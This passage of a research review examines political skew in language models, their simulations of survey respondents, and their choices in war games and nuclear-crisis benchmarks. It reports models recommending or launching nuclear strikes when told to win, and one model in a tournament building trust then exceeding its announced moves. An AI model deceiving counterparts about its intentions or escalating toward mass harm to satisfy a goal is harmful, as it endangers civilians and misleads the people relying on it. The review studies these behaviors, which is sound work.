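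Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether the differences appear in ordinary use by giving five newer models political questions that users had asked ChatGPT. A panel of three other language models classified the answers as liberal, conservative or neutral. On 90 questions about war and the military, four of the newer models leaned liberal. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast leaned conservative by 5.7 percentage points, although its answers on criminal justice leaned liberal. The classification doesn't show whether any of the answers recommended force, because both liberals and conservatives can support or oppose a war.

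### Evidence on direction, none on extremity

All of this evidence shows which side a corpus or a model takes, and sometimes how consistently, but not how extreme its positions are. The worry that angry and uncompromising people write too much of the training text is mainly a worry that extreme positions are overrepresented.

An average can hide how opinions are distributed. Suppose researchers rate opinions on military retaliation from 1 (never retaliate) to 5 (retaliate with maximum force).

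| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Corpus | 40% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 40% |

Strong positions make up 80% of the text but only 20% of public opinion. Yet both average 3, and both score 0 on the measure (S − O)/(S + O) because supporters and opponents are equally numerous. By either corpus study's methods, the text would match the public perfectly.

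The studies had some of the information needed to detect such a difference but discarded it. Xu and colleagues had a rating from 1 to 5 for every document but used only the average. Reporting the full distribution would have helped only partly, because the survey offered two answers and so did not record how strongly people held their opinions. Ceron and colleagues tested their classifiers on news articles that people had rated from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right), but they reduced those ratings to left, neutral and right.

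No study appears to have measured how extreme the policy positions in a training corpus are and compared the result with a representative survey. Some experiments come close. Feng and colleagues divided their partisan text at January 20, 2017, the day of Donald Trump's first inauguration, on the theory that political writing became more polarized afterwards. In most cases, the later text moved the models further from the center than the earlier text did. This would be expected if models absorb extreme views, but Feng and colleagues did not measure how extreme the two sets of text were. The later text may simply have taken its own side more consistently.

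The researchers' scoring also can't separate how consistently a model agrees from how strongly it agrees. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they had it complete the sentence "I ___ with this statement." They counted the answer as strong agreement if words such as "agree" were sufficiently more probable than words such as "disagree". A model that was almost certain to write "agree" would therefore count as agreeing strongly, even with a mild statement. In a further test, training RoBERTa for longer and on more partisan text did not push its scores towards the ends of the scale.

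Aldahoul and colleagues found that about half of the models' positions on individual issues were to the left of the average strong Democrat, while about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican. This finding has a similar problem, because a score beyond the average partisan's may indicate extreme positions or only the absence of the disagreements found in any group of people. Suppose 80% of strong Democrats give the liberal answer to each of ten questions. The average strong Democrat then gives eight liberal answers. A model that always gives the group's most common answer gives ten, so it scores further left than the average member without taking any position that most members reject. The models answered with randomness turned off, which favors this kind of uniformity.

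Elbouanani and colleagues distinguished moderate from radical simulated users. In conversations where these users chose their own positions, the tested models had accepted the arguments of 82% of left-wing users and 71% of radical left-wing users by the fifth turn, compared with 37% of right-wing users and 19% of radical right-wing users. The models were therefore less receptive to radical users on both sides. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that models favor extreme positions, but it concerns post-trained models and doesn't show what their corpora contain.

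Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, trained a small model on text from six online communities, including a Reddit forum against pandemic restrictions that Reddit later banned. The resulting models differed in how they wrote about religious, ethnic and other groups. Wald and Pfahler measured sentiment and toxicity, so the results don't show which policies the models would support.

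A direct test would need a survey with graded options, such as no response, sanctions, a limited strike, an invasion and a nuclear strike. Researchers would rate the documents in a corpus on the same scale and compare the whole distributions, including the share at each end. They would also need to draw many answers from the base model for each question, because the most likely answer could be "sanctions" whether the model gives a nuclear strike a probability of one in a thousand or one in ten.

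## What models do when asked to speak for a group

Most of the answers in the previous section were a model's default answers, which it gives when a user asks what it thinks of a policy. A user can also describe a person, such as a 45-year-old conservative woman from Ohio, and ask the model to answer as that person, which Grief-Albert and colleagues call "emulation". Or the user can ask what percentage of conservative women would choose each answer, which they call "estimation".

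A model can be skewed in one kind of answer and not in the others. In the Iran story described earlier, 56% of Americans preferred a nuclear strike to an invasion. A model could advise against the strike by default, choose it every time it plays a Republican, and still put public support at 56%. Extreme comments in the corpus might distort how the model portrays a typical Republican without distorting its estimate of public support, because the corpus also contains articles that report poll results.

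### Too little variety and too much division

In 2023, researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 stand in for 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES) and rate parties and social groups from 0 to 100. The overall averages looked realistic, but Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) point out in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* that the simulated subgroups were more partisan than the real ones. Simulated partisans rated their own party about 60 points above the other party, compared with about 55 points for real partisans. This gap varied about half as much among the simulated people as among the real ones (a standard deviation of 16 points, compared with 31).

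Too little variety and too much division can easily occur together. For example, a country might have equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, who rate a proposed air strike from 0 (strongly opposed) to 10 (strongly in favor).

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between party averages | Standard deviation, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real public | half say 2, half say 6 | half say 4, half say 8 | 2 | 2.24 |
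| Simulated public | all say 3 | all say 7 | 4 | 2.00 |

The national average is 5 in both rows. The simulation doubles the gap between the parties, but its overall spread is smaller because nobody in it disagrees with their own party. No simulated respondent gives a rating of 2 or 8, although half of the real public did. This kind of caricature therefore differs from extremity skew, because it exaggerates the gap between the parties but removes the strongest opinions.

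The share of variation that party membership explains is a convenient measure of caricature. In the real public above, the variance between parties is 1 and the total variance is 5, so party explains 20% of the variation, compared with 100% in the simulation.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, play respondents to two real surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% among simulated ones. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% and 60–69%. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

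These are the most dramatic cases. On the American survey, the median excess was only 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. Part of that may be an artifact of sample size, though an excess of 65 points is far too large to explain that way. The researchers simulated only about 100 respondents per question, and in a sample that small, dividing respondents into seven groups would seem to explain about 6% of the variation even if everyone answered at random.

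Chen and colleagues also compared the role-playing models with a simple lookup table, which predicts that each person will give the most common answer among people with similar demographics. The table correctly predicted 59% of the American answers, and no model did better. On the international survey, the table was right for 39% of answers and the best model for 28%.

### One model, two kinds of answer

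In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), Gong, Sanders and Schneier compared role-play with direct estimates, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for both. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study and divided its respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. For each group, the model answered every question 20 times as a randomly selected member. Separately, it estimated what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

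The role-played answers varied far too little. Their standard deviation was on average 0.423 points below the real one, on answer scales with two to five options, and often all 20 answers were identical. The direct estimates varied slightly too much, with a standard deviation 0.042 points too high, but they fitted the whole distribution better than the role-played answers in 77% of cases.

The answers are uniform because the model keeps giving the answer it predicts is most common in the group, as the model did in the earlier example of the strong Democrats. Role-play therefore works best when a group is almost unanimous, and Gong and colleagues found some cases of this.

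Although the direct estimates had a realistic spread, their average answer was still off by about 15% of the length of the scale. The error was 6.5 percentage points larger for very conservative groups than for moderates, and 1.3 points larger for very liberal groups than for moderates.

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and its training data ends after the survey's publication, so that data may include summaries of the results. The comparison between the two methods doesn't depend on where the information came from, however. The model had fairly good information about how much people disagree, but its role-played answers did not reflect it. Similarly, a model's accurate estimate of public opinion on a war is no evidence that its own advice follows that opinion.

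### Results from newer models

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested direct estimates from 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. It expressed each model's accuracy as the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate. If a share θ_k of the population chooses option k, a random sample of n people has an expected squared error of V/n, where V = Σ θ_k(1 − θ_k). A model whose average squared error is G is therefore as accurate as a random sample of r = V/G respondents.

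On 961 questions from older surveys, the models' estimates were about as accurate as a random sample of between 6 and 23 people. On 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after every model had been trained, they were about as accurate as a sample of between 7 and 49. When 60% of the public supports a policy, a sample of 49 people is typically off by about 7 percentage points, and a sample of seven by about 19. The best models give a useful rough picture, but an ordinary national poll of 1,000 people is far more precise.

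Larger and more expensive models did better, but role-play helped little. A panel of 16 simulated individuals was not consistently more accurate than a single direct estimate. The averages also obscure some large failures, as the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

Direct estimates can also be skewed in one direction. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined daily predictions that models made during the 2024 American presidential campaign. All nine model versions in the comparison overestimated the share of people with a favorable opinion of Kamala Harris. The median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls, and internet access did not reliably reduce the error. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions. The comparison is imperfect because the models were predicting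 an exit poll of voters, while most of the polls had interviewed adults or registered voters weeks or months before the election. The models are also two years old, so the result is weak evidence of how large the error is today.

Newer models don't always give overly uniform answers when they role-play. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026), three models played 340 respondents to an American survey, using six facts about each person. On whether vaccines are safe, GPT-5.4-mini's answers had about a quarter of the variance of the respondents' real answers, Gemini 3 Flash's had 91%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's had 164%. An ordinary statistical model given the same six facts reached 71%. Some loss of variety is therefore normal for any method that predicts each person's most likely answer, but GPT-5.4-mini lost much more.

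The models also erred in opposite directions. In the survey, 70% of respondents agreed that vaccines are safe and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini had everyone agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 34% disagree.

About 26% of the respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, but all three models gave this answer for at most 5% of them. This resembles extremity skew, because the middle of the scale is nearly empty. However, on a second question, about confidence in the government's oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety, the models chose the middle option too often, so they did not avoid the middle in general.

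Huang and Lee suggest that many people choose "neither agree nor disagree" because they have no opinion, whereas a model infers a position from every profile. People with no opinion on a subject also rarely write about it online, so training data may contain too little text for a model to learn how common they are. Nobody has tested whether this contributes to the error.

### Training text, post-training or wording?

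Exaggerated differences between groups could come from partisan text in the corpus, from post-training, or from how a researcher describes the person. The best evidence on post-training comes from Grief-Albert and colleagues. The base models in their study made the differences between groups too small, while the post-trained versions of the same models made them about twice their actual size.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
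|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.70 | 2.06 |

*Average difference between groups, relative to real respondents (1 = realistic)*

Post-training is a likely cause of the exaggeration. Base models imitate their training data more directly than assistants do, so if partisan posts were enough to produce caricature, the base models should have exaggerated too, but they did the opposite. Some of the difference could come from the prompts, because the base models continued an interview transcript while the post-trained models followed an instruction to play a participant. The test also covered only 59 economic questions and fairly small models.

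Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that models may lose variety when they play other people because post-training creates a single assistant character, which then plays every role. A simpler possibility is that post-training just makes a model's output less random. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The description of the person also matters. Michailidis and colleagues built personas from respondents to the 2020 ANES, listing each respondent's party, vote, and loves and hates. If a respondent had rated a politician at 10 or lower out of 100, the persona included a statement such as "You hate Donald Trump". With these full personas, the simulated partisans' preference for their own party was 15 points larger than in the survey. Removing the lists of loves and hates alone brought it down to the survey value.

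Other exaggerations remained. Simulated Democrats and Republicans described each other as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and these judgments softened only when the researchers also removed the party label. By the time they had removed the vote too, the personas' preference for their own party had fallen below the survey value. No version of the personas matched every benchmark, so a simulation that gets one result right may get others wrong.

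Michailidis and colleagues think the problem may be salience. A survey records what people think of a party, but not how often they think about it. In a prompt, each recorded answer becomes an instruction that is always active. A citizen who thinks about politics once a month is then portrayed as bringing it up in every conversation, much like the frequent posters described earlier. Adding a love or hatred of soccer to the personas did not reduce the effect.

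Wording can also change which side a simulated person takes. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used choices that 3,268 adults in Chile, France and Brazil had made between pairs of policy proposals. Models chose between the same pairs, given only each person's age, sex and position on a numbered left–right scale. In one model, labeling the ends of that scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" changed 20.5% to 28.1% of the choices. In Chile, the model's left–right divisions ran opposite to the real ones (a correlation of −0.44) until the labels were added, which raised the correlation to 0.41.

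The labels did not restore variety among the simulated people. When the researchers mapped people by their choices, the variance in simulated people's positions was between 0.4% and 10.5% of that in real people's positions in the main comparisons. In Chile, the labels reduced the variance further. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because three facts can't capture what makes people differ. Still, the result shows that a simulation can roughly reproduce the divide between left and right while losing most of the disagreement within each side.

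Models respond differently to the same persona, so its wording can't fully explain their responses. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) had five open models play 100 survey respondents and choose friends from among the others, then compared the choices with what the respondents had said about the politics of their friends and family. Three models separated Democrats and Republicans too much. The other two mainly gave people, including Republicans, too few Republican contacts. Moving the person's vote from the end of the description to the beginning made little difference to these errors.

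This test somewhat exaggerates the separation if people would choose more like-minded company than they have, since nobody chooses their relatives and most people meet only those who live or work nearby. But that doesn't explain why the models disagree. The disagreement must come from differences in their training data, post-training or size, and the study can't separate these causes.

The experiments therefore show that wording can create or remove particular exaggerations, and they give strong reason to suspect that post-training is also a cause. None of them changed the pretraining text, so the effect of extreme online opinion is unmeasured. Such opinion could supply the stereotypes that post-training then amplifies. Researchers could test this by training two models that differ only in whether their corpus includes partisan discussion, then asking both to answer as the same people.

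### Briefing officials on public opinion

An official who wants to know whether the public would support a strike on another country could simulate a few hundred voters and count their answers, as in a poll, but this is probably the worst way to use a model. Chen and colleagues found that simulated respondents inflated differences between groups two- to fourfold, and that models misidentified the group with the strongest view in at least half the cases. The official might conclude that the governing party's voters are united behind a strike when they are divided.

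Asking a model for percentages is cheaper and usually better, but an official can't reliably check the estimate by asking a second model. Bang and colleagues found that when the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93% of the time. On the older surveys, all 16 models combined were as accurate as a sample of 25 respondents, barely better than the best model alone.

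Estimates are also weaker for publics that are less represented online. On the surveys covering Africa, Latin America and a broad range of other countries, even the best model's estimates were only as accurate as a survey of 13 to 17 respondents. Opinion in the country under attack may therefore be harder to estimate than opinion at home.

A model can seem more accurate than it is when asked a familiar survey question. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey whose results are widely available, and at most 79 on any of the other older surveys. Bang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized some of the answers. A model that correctly reports how Americans answered the Iran question in 2015 may also be repeating a published figure, and an official would learn little from that figure about opinion in a new crisis.

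Real poll results improve estimates of public opinion more than better prompts or additional models do. When a weekly American poll repeated a question within five weeks, the earlier result was as accurate an estimate as a survey of 286 people, while the models' unaided estimates were as accurate as surveys of 18 to 86 people. A model can therefore add little to the national figure when a recent poll has asked the same question. It is more useful for breaking that figure down by group. The strongest model's unaided estimates of a group's opinion were as accurate as a survey of 27 people, and including the poll's overall result in the prompt raised that to 163.

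## Model decisions in war games and nuclear crises

In a war game, players act as governments or commanders in an invented crisis and decide what to do at each turn. Such games test the last step in the argument, whether a skew in a model's opinions shows in decisions with consequences. Those decisions are hard to trace to the pretraining data because they also depend on the rules, the prompt and the model's post-training.

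### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put one model at a time in charge of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The prompts gave each nation a history and goals, which sometimes conflicted, and described the actions as having real-world consequences. The researchers scored a de-escalating action at −2, posturing at 4, nonviolent escalation at 12, violence at 28 and nuclear attack at 60. They tested five models in three starting situations, running the game ten times for each combination. Four of the models were post-trained, and the fifth was the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

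| Model (neutral start) | Violent actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |

The base model used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions from all three starting situations, while the post-trained GPT-4 never used them. The corpus could contain a strong bias towards nuclear war that post-training suppresses, but the base model could also have been choosing actions more or less at random. Its written strategy often had little to do with the game. It once recited the opening text of *Star Wars* and then started peace negotiations. Another time it wrote "blahblah blahblah blah" and increased its military capacity. It explained one nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." A program choosing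 at random would pick each of the 27 actions about 3.7% of the time, so if two of them were nuclear, it would use nuclear weapons about 7% of the time without any bias towards war.

The ranking also depends on the measure. GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher escalation score than the base model because the score adds up actions, and GPT-3.5 took about twice as many. About half of GPT-3.5's score came from posturing.

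Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to escalate from research on international relations, which focuses more on how conflicts escalate than on how they calm down. They did not test this idea.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a war game about a US crisis with China near Taiwan. The experts advised the US president in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams. Of the 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9.

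All three models were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. After a restrained first move, however, 73% of GPT-4's teams and about 85% of the other two models' teams took aggressive action in the second move, compared with 65% of the expert teams. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts when they decided without first writing out a discussion among the players. When they had to write out the discussion, they became more aggressive and more like the experts.

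Later work showed that a user can easily change such results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reran part of the eight-nation game with a small Mistral model. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, cut the score by up to 48%. At a very low temperature, a model almost always picks the most probable token, so much of the escalation at the normal setting came from less probable choices.

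### A tournament between nuclear powers

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could react to the other's choice until the next turn.

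The models chose from 30 actions described in words. For the analysis, Payne placed these on a numbered escalation ladder:

- −95 to −5: eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture
- 0: a return to the positions held before the crisis
- 3 to 100: diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure
- 125 to 350: nuclear signals, demonstrations and threats
- 450: a tactical nuclear strike on a military target
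- 575 and 725: larger nuclear attacks
- 850 and 950: threats to destroy the opponent's cities, and final preparations to do so
- 1,000: a nuclear attack on the capital and population centers

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached 850 or higher | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached 1,000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
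| Won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

*Percentages are of each model's 14 appearances, with games against itself counted twice. Wins exclude those games.*

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached 450 or higher. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the figure also includes moves at 850 and 950, which are threats. It may therefore overstate how often models detonated a weapon.

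Claude built trust by doing what it announced when the stakes were low, then often went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against the other two models. When it played itself, neither side went above 125 in 40 turns.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. The median of its highest moves was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games that ended after 12 to 20 turns. It reached 450 in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of the others. Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not be the whole cause, because the two kinds of game used different scenarios. One of the deadline scenarios warned of an imminent enemy first strike, and another threatened the destruction of the player's government.

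Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose a move at 125 or above, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's attacks at 1,000 were accidents. It had chosen 950 in one case and 725 in the other, and had described the second move as "strictly limited" to military targets.

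Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once in the tournament's approximately 650 moves, on the fourth turn of the scenario about an enemy first strike. The prompt for that scenario included the words "Success requires decisive nuclear action".

No model made a concession, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory move any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in.

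The rules are a simpler explanation. After each turn, the side with the higher move gained territory in proportion to the gap. A game could end through a large enough territorial lead, surrender, mutual destruction or the turn limit, but not through a negotiated settlement. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory and got nothing in return. The rules also rewarded using a nuclear weapon first, because threats at 850 and 950 counted only as 350 until one side had used a nuclear weapon. People who wanted to win might avoid concessions under these rules too, but the tournament had no human players for comparison.

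### Nuclear questions without a winner

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, introduced earlier, tests the advice models give when they have no game to win. Jensen and colleagues gave its scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the options were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

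Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, from another Chinese developer. The models were often inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

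Across all models, nuclear options made up 31% of the advice to North Korea but about 10% of the advice to the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the share of nuclear options for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

A model that was forceful on one subject was not necessarily forceful on others. Claude was among the most restrained in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GPT-5.2 was among the most cooperative on arms control. When asked whether a country should build nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. If a corpus made a model generally hawkish, its answers would probably be more consistent across subjects.

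### The same decision in four languages

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether the language of a prompt changes a model's decision. Nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, on the last move of a contest with Beta over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would eliminate Beta and win the game with no risk of retaliation. The prompt presented the contest as an academic game, included the line "Your leadership expects you to WIN", and didn't mention civilians or morality.

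Alpha was losing badly in one scenario, tied in another and far ahead in the third. The table shows how often each model launched in the third scenario, where Alpha would win without a launch. Each percentage comes from 30 runs.

| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
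| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 87% | 100% | 97% |

The Claude models also launched less often in Japanese in the other scenarios. When the sides were tied, Sonnet launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When Alpha was losing, Opus launched in 90% of English runs and 43% of Japanese ones. The five models at the bottom of the table usually launched regardless of the language.

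In Touchent's experiment, the language Sonnet was told to reason in affected its launch rate more than the language of the prompt did. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%.

This is some evidence that training text influences decisions. The 93% and 37% results came from the same model, scenario and English prompt, except for the language named in the prompt, so the difference must come from what the model learned about using the two languages. Touchent points out that Japanese has a large vocabulary for the victims and remains of atomic bombing, much of it without an English equivalent. An influence from Japanese text is also plausible because, in an experiment described earlier, Chinese news articles changed a model's answers to questions in Chinese.

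But the influence could come from post-training rather than the pretraining corpus, since a developer may use different examples in each language, or far fewer in Japanese than in English. Touchent did not have access to the pretraining or post-training data. The cultural explanation also doesn't fit every result. French made Sonnet as restrained as Japanese did in the scenario that Alpha was already winning, and it made Gemini Pro launch every time. The Japanese word for Hiroshima appeared once in 8,646 recorded explanations.

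A small change in wording could have a large effect. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised Sonnet's launch rate on the English prompt from 40% to 93%, almost as large a difference as that between reasoning in English and in Japanese. Claude Opus translated the prompts, and its translations could also have affected the main results, but not the comparison that used the same English prompt.

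The experiment compares languages, and the training text in each includes forums, newspapers, novels and history books. Even if that text caused the difference in results, the experiment isn't evidence that extreme online opinion was responsible. Attributing the launches in English to hostile posts would require evidence that Japanese text contains fewer calls for nuclear attack, which no study here measured.

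### Why do models escalate?

Five explanations fit at least some of these results. They can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Hostile talk online | Angry or contemptuous reasoning, and more force when the model plays a hostile character |
| Strategic studies literature | Reasoning about deterrence and credibility, and advice that follows each country's known doctrine |
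| History and fiction | Moves that resemble the course of real wars or familiar plots |
| Game framing | Large changes when the goals, rules or time limit change |
| Post-training | Different decisions by models with the same corpus but different later training |

None of these war-game studies identifies hostile forum text as a cause of escalation, and none tested the effect of removing it from a corpus. The indirect evidence mostly counts against it as a cause. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), six models played four crisis exercises that university students in the United States had also played. The models' choices became more severe from the first round to the second, as the students' did, but the models justified their choices mainly by appealing to stability, cooperation and reducing risk, with little adversarial reasoning.

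Lamparth and colleagues tried describing every player on a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath". Neither description significantly changed any model's decisions. If the models had learned aggression as a trait of hostile speakers, the sociopath description should have led to more aggressive decisions.

Neither result rules out the explanation. Post-training could make a model's language polite without changing its preferences, and the reasons a model gives may not determine its choice. The GPT models may also have been bad at playing characters.

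The models have clearly learned from strategic studies literature. In Payne's tournament, they often justified escalation by the need to protect their credibility or to act before an opportunity passed. When Jensen and colleagues reviewed a small sample of answers, a quarter of those written for China referred to its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

However, such knowledge can restrain a model as well as make it more aggressive. Elbaum and Panter ran the only experiment that added strategic literature to a prompt. They gave their model a 50-word summary of research on escalation, and it became slightly more peaceful, with its average score falling by 8%. The summary mostly warned about misunderstandings between opponents, so this result is weak evidence of how pretraining on thousands of documents about deterrence affects a model. Payne's prompts also mentioned "escalation control",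 which may have encouraged the models to reason like strategists.

The base model in the eight-nation game showed the clearest signs of drawing on fiction. It recited *Star Wars* and once addressed its plans to Morpheus, a character in *The Matrix*. Its actions after both were mostly peaceful, so these examples don't show that training on thrillers makes models more aggressive.

A model that imitated history would rarely use nuclear weapons, since no country has used one in war since 1945. The benchmark answers fit this pattern, but the tournament results don't. Payne based the two countries on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and argues that a model copying the Cold War would have managed the crisis carefully and not used nuclear weapons.

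Game framing is the explanation with the strongest support, because when researchers changed the framing, the models' decisions changed. Rivera and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions when they removed the nations' goals, although its average escalation score didn't change significantly. The de-escalation prompt in the later rerun had a much larger effect.

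GPT-5.2 took part in the benchmark, the tournament and the language experiment, so its decisions can be compared across all three. It chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its benchmark answers. In Payne's open-ended games, it usually stopped at nuclear signals, but it reached 450 or higher in every game with a deadline. In the Alpha and Beta game, where a launch guaranteed victory and had no stated downside, it launched in every English run. The model had the same pretraining in all three studies, so the corpus alone can't explain these differences. The studies may also have used different settings, such as how long the model could reason, but those aren't part of the corpus either.

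Framing can't explain why models differ when they receive the same prompt. When the Alpha and Beta game was run in English with the sides tied, Claude Opus never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. The survey about Iran also showed that people don't always choose restraint in stories with limited options.

**Post-training.** The contrast between GPT-4 and its base version supports this explanation, but the base model may not have been playing properly, and its prompt was shorter and lacked the list of past actions. Payne suspects that post-training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that deadline pressure overcame this reluctance without removing it entirely. That would fit the model's attempts to spare cities even while using nuclear weapons. But the models in the tournament came from three companies with different corpora, so the results can't separate the effects of pretraining from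 those of post-training.

Post-training could also increase escalation by teaching a model to follow instructions. Lamparth and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese ships more often when the briefing included the president's priorities of protecting American troops, limiting damage to the fleet and avoiding escalation. Following instructions closely makes a model useful, but it may also make the model more dangerous when it is ordered to win.

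The two-model experiment proposed earlier for role-play could also help separate these causes. One model would be trained on a corpus with partisan discussion and the other on a corpus without it. Researchers would give both models the same post-training and have them play the same crisis with and without an instruction to win. They would also need to test both base models, in case post-training hides a difference that pretraining created.

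### Military use in 2025 and 2026

Elbaum and Panter wrote in July 2025 that American national security agencies had begun to use language models, including business versions of ChatGPT. Developers were also building applications to help senior officials plan for possible crises and draw up courses of action, tasks close to those the models perform in war games.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 involved AI on a much larger scale. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with help from the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) describes AI as helping American forces find and choose targets.

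Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports a senior Pentagon official's statement that the US military had used xAI's Grok in its attacks on Iran. An adversary linked to Iran also tried to use Claude to target American naval forces, according to an Anthropic report described in CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

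Finding targets is a different task from deciding whether to start or widen a war. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the military uses targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. These systems don't address whether more strikes lead to victory. The war games test advice on that larger question, so they provide little evidence about how often a model would pick the wrong target.

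Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model can still influence these decisions by helping to write the assessments and options that leaders see. Rivera and colleagues expect real users to give models goals and background information, much as their own prompts did. An official who asks how to win before a deadline might then get more forceful advice than a colleague who asks the same model how to end the crisis.

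## Model judgments of blame, harm and punishment

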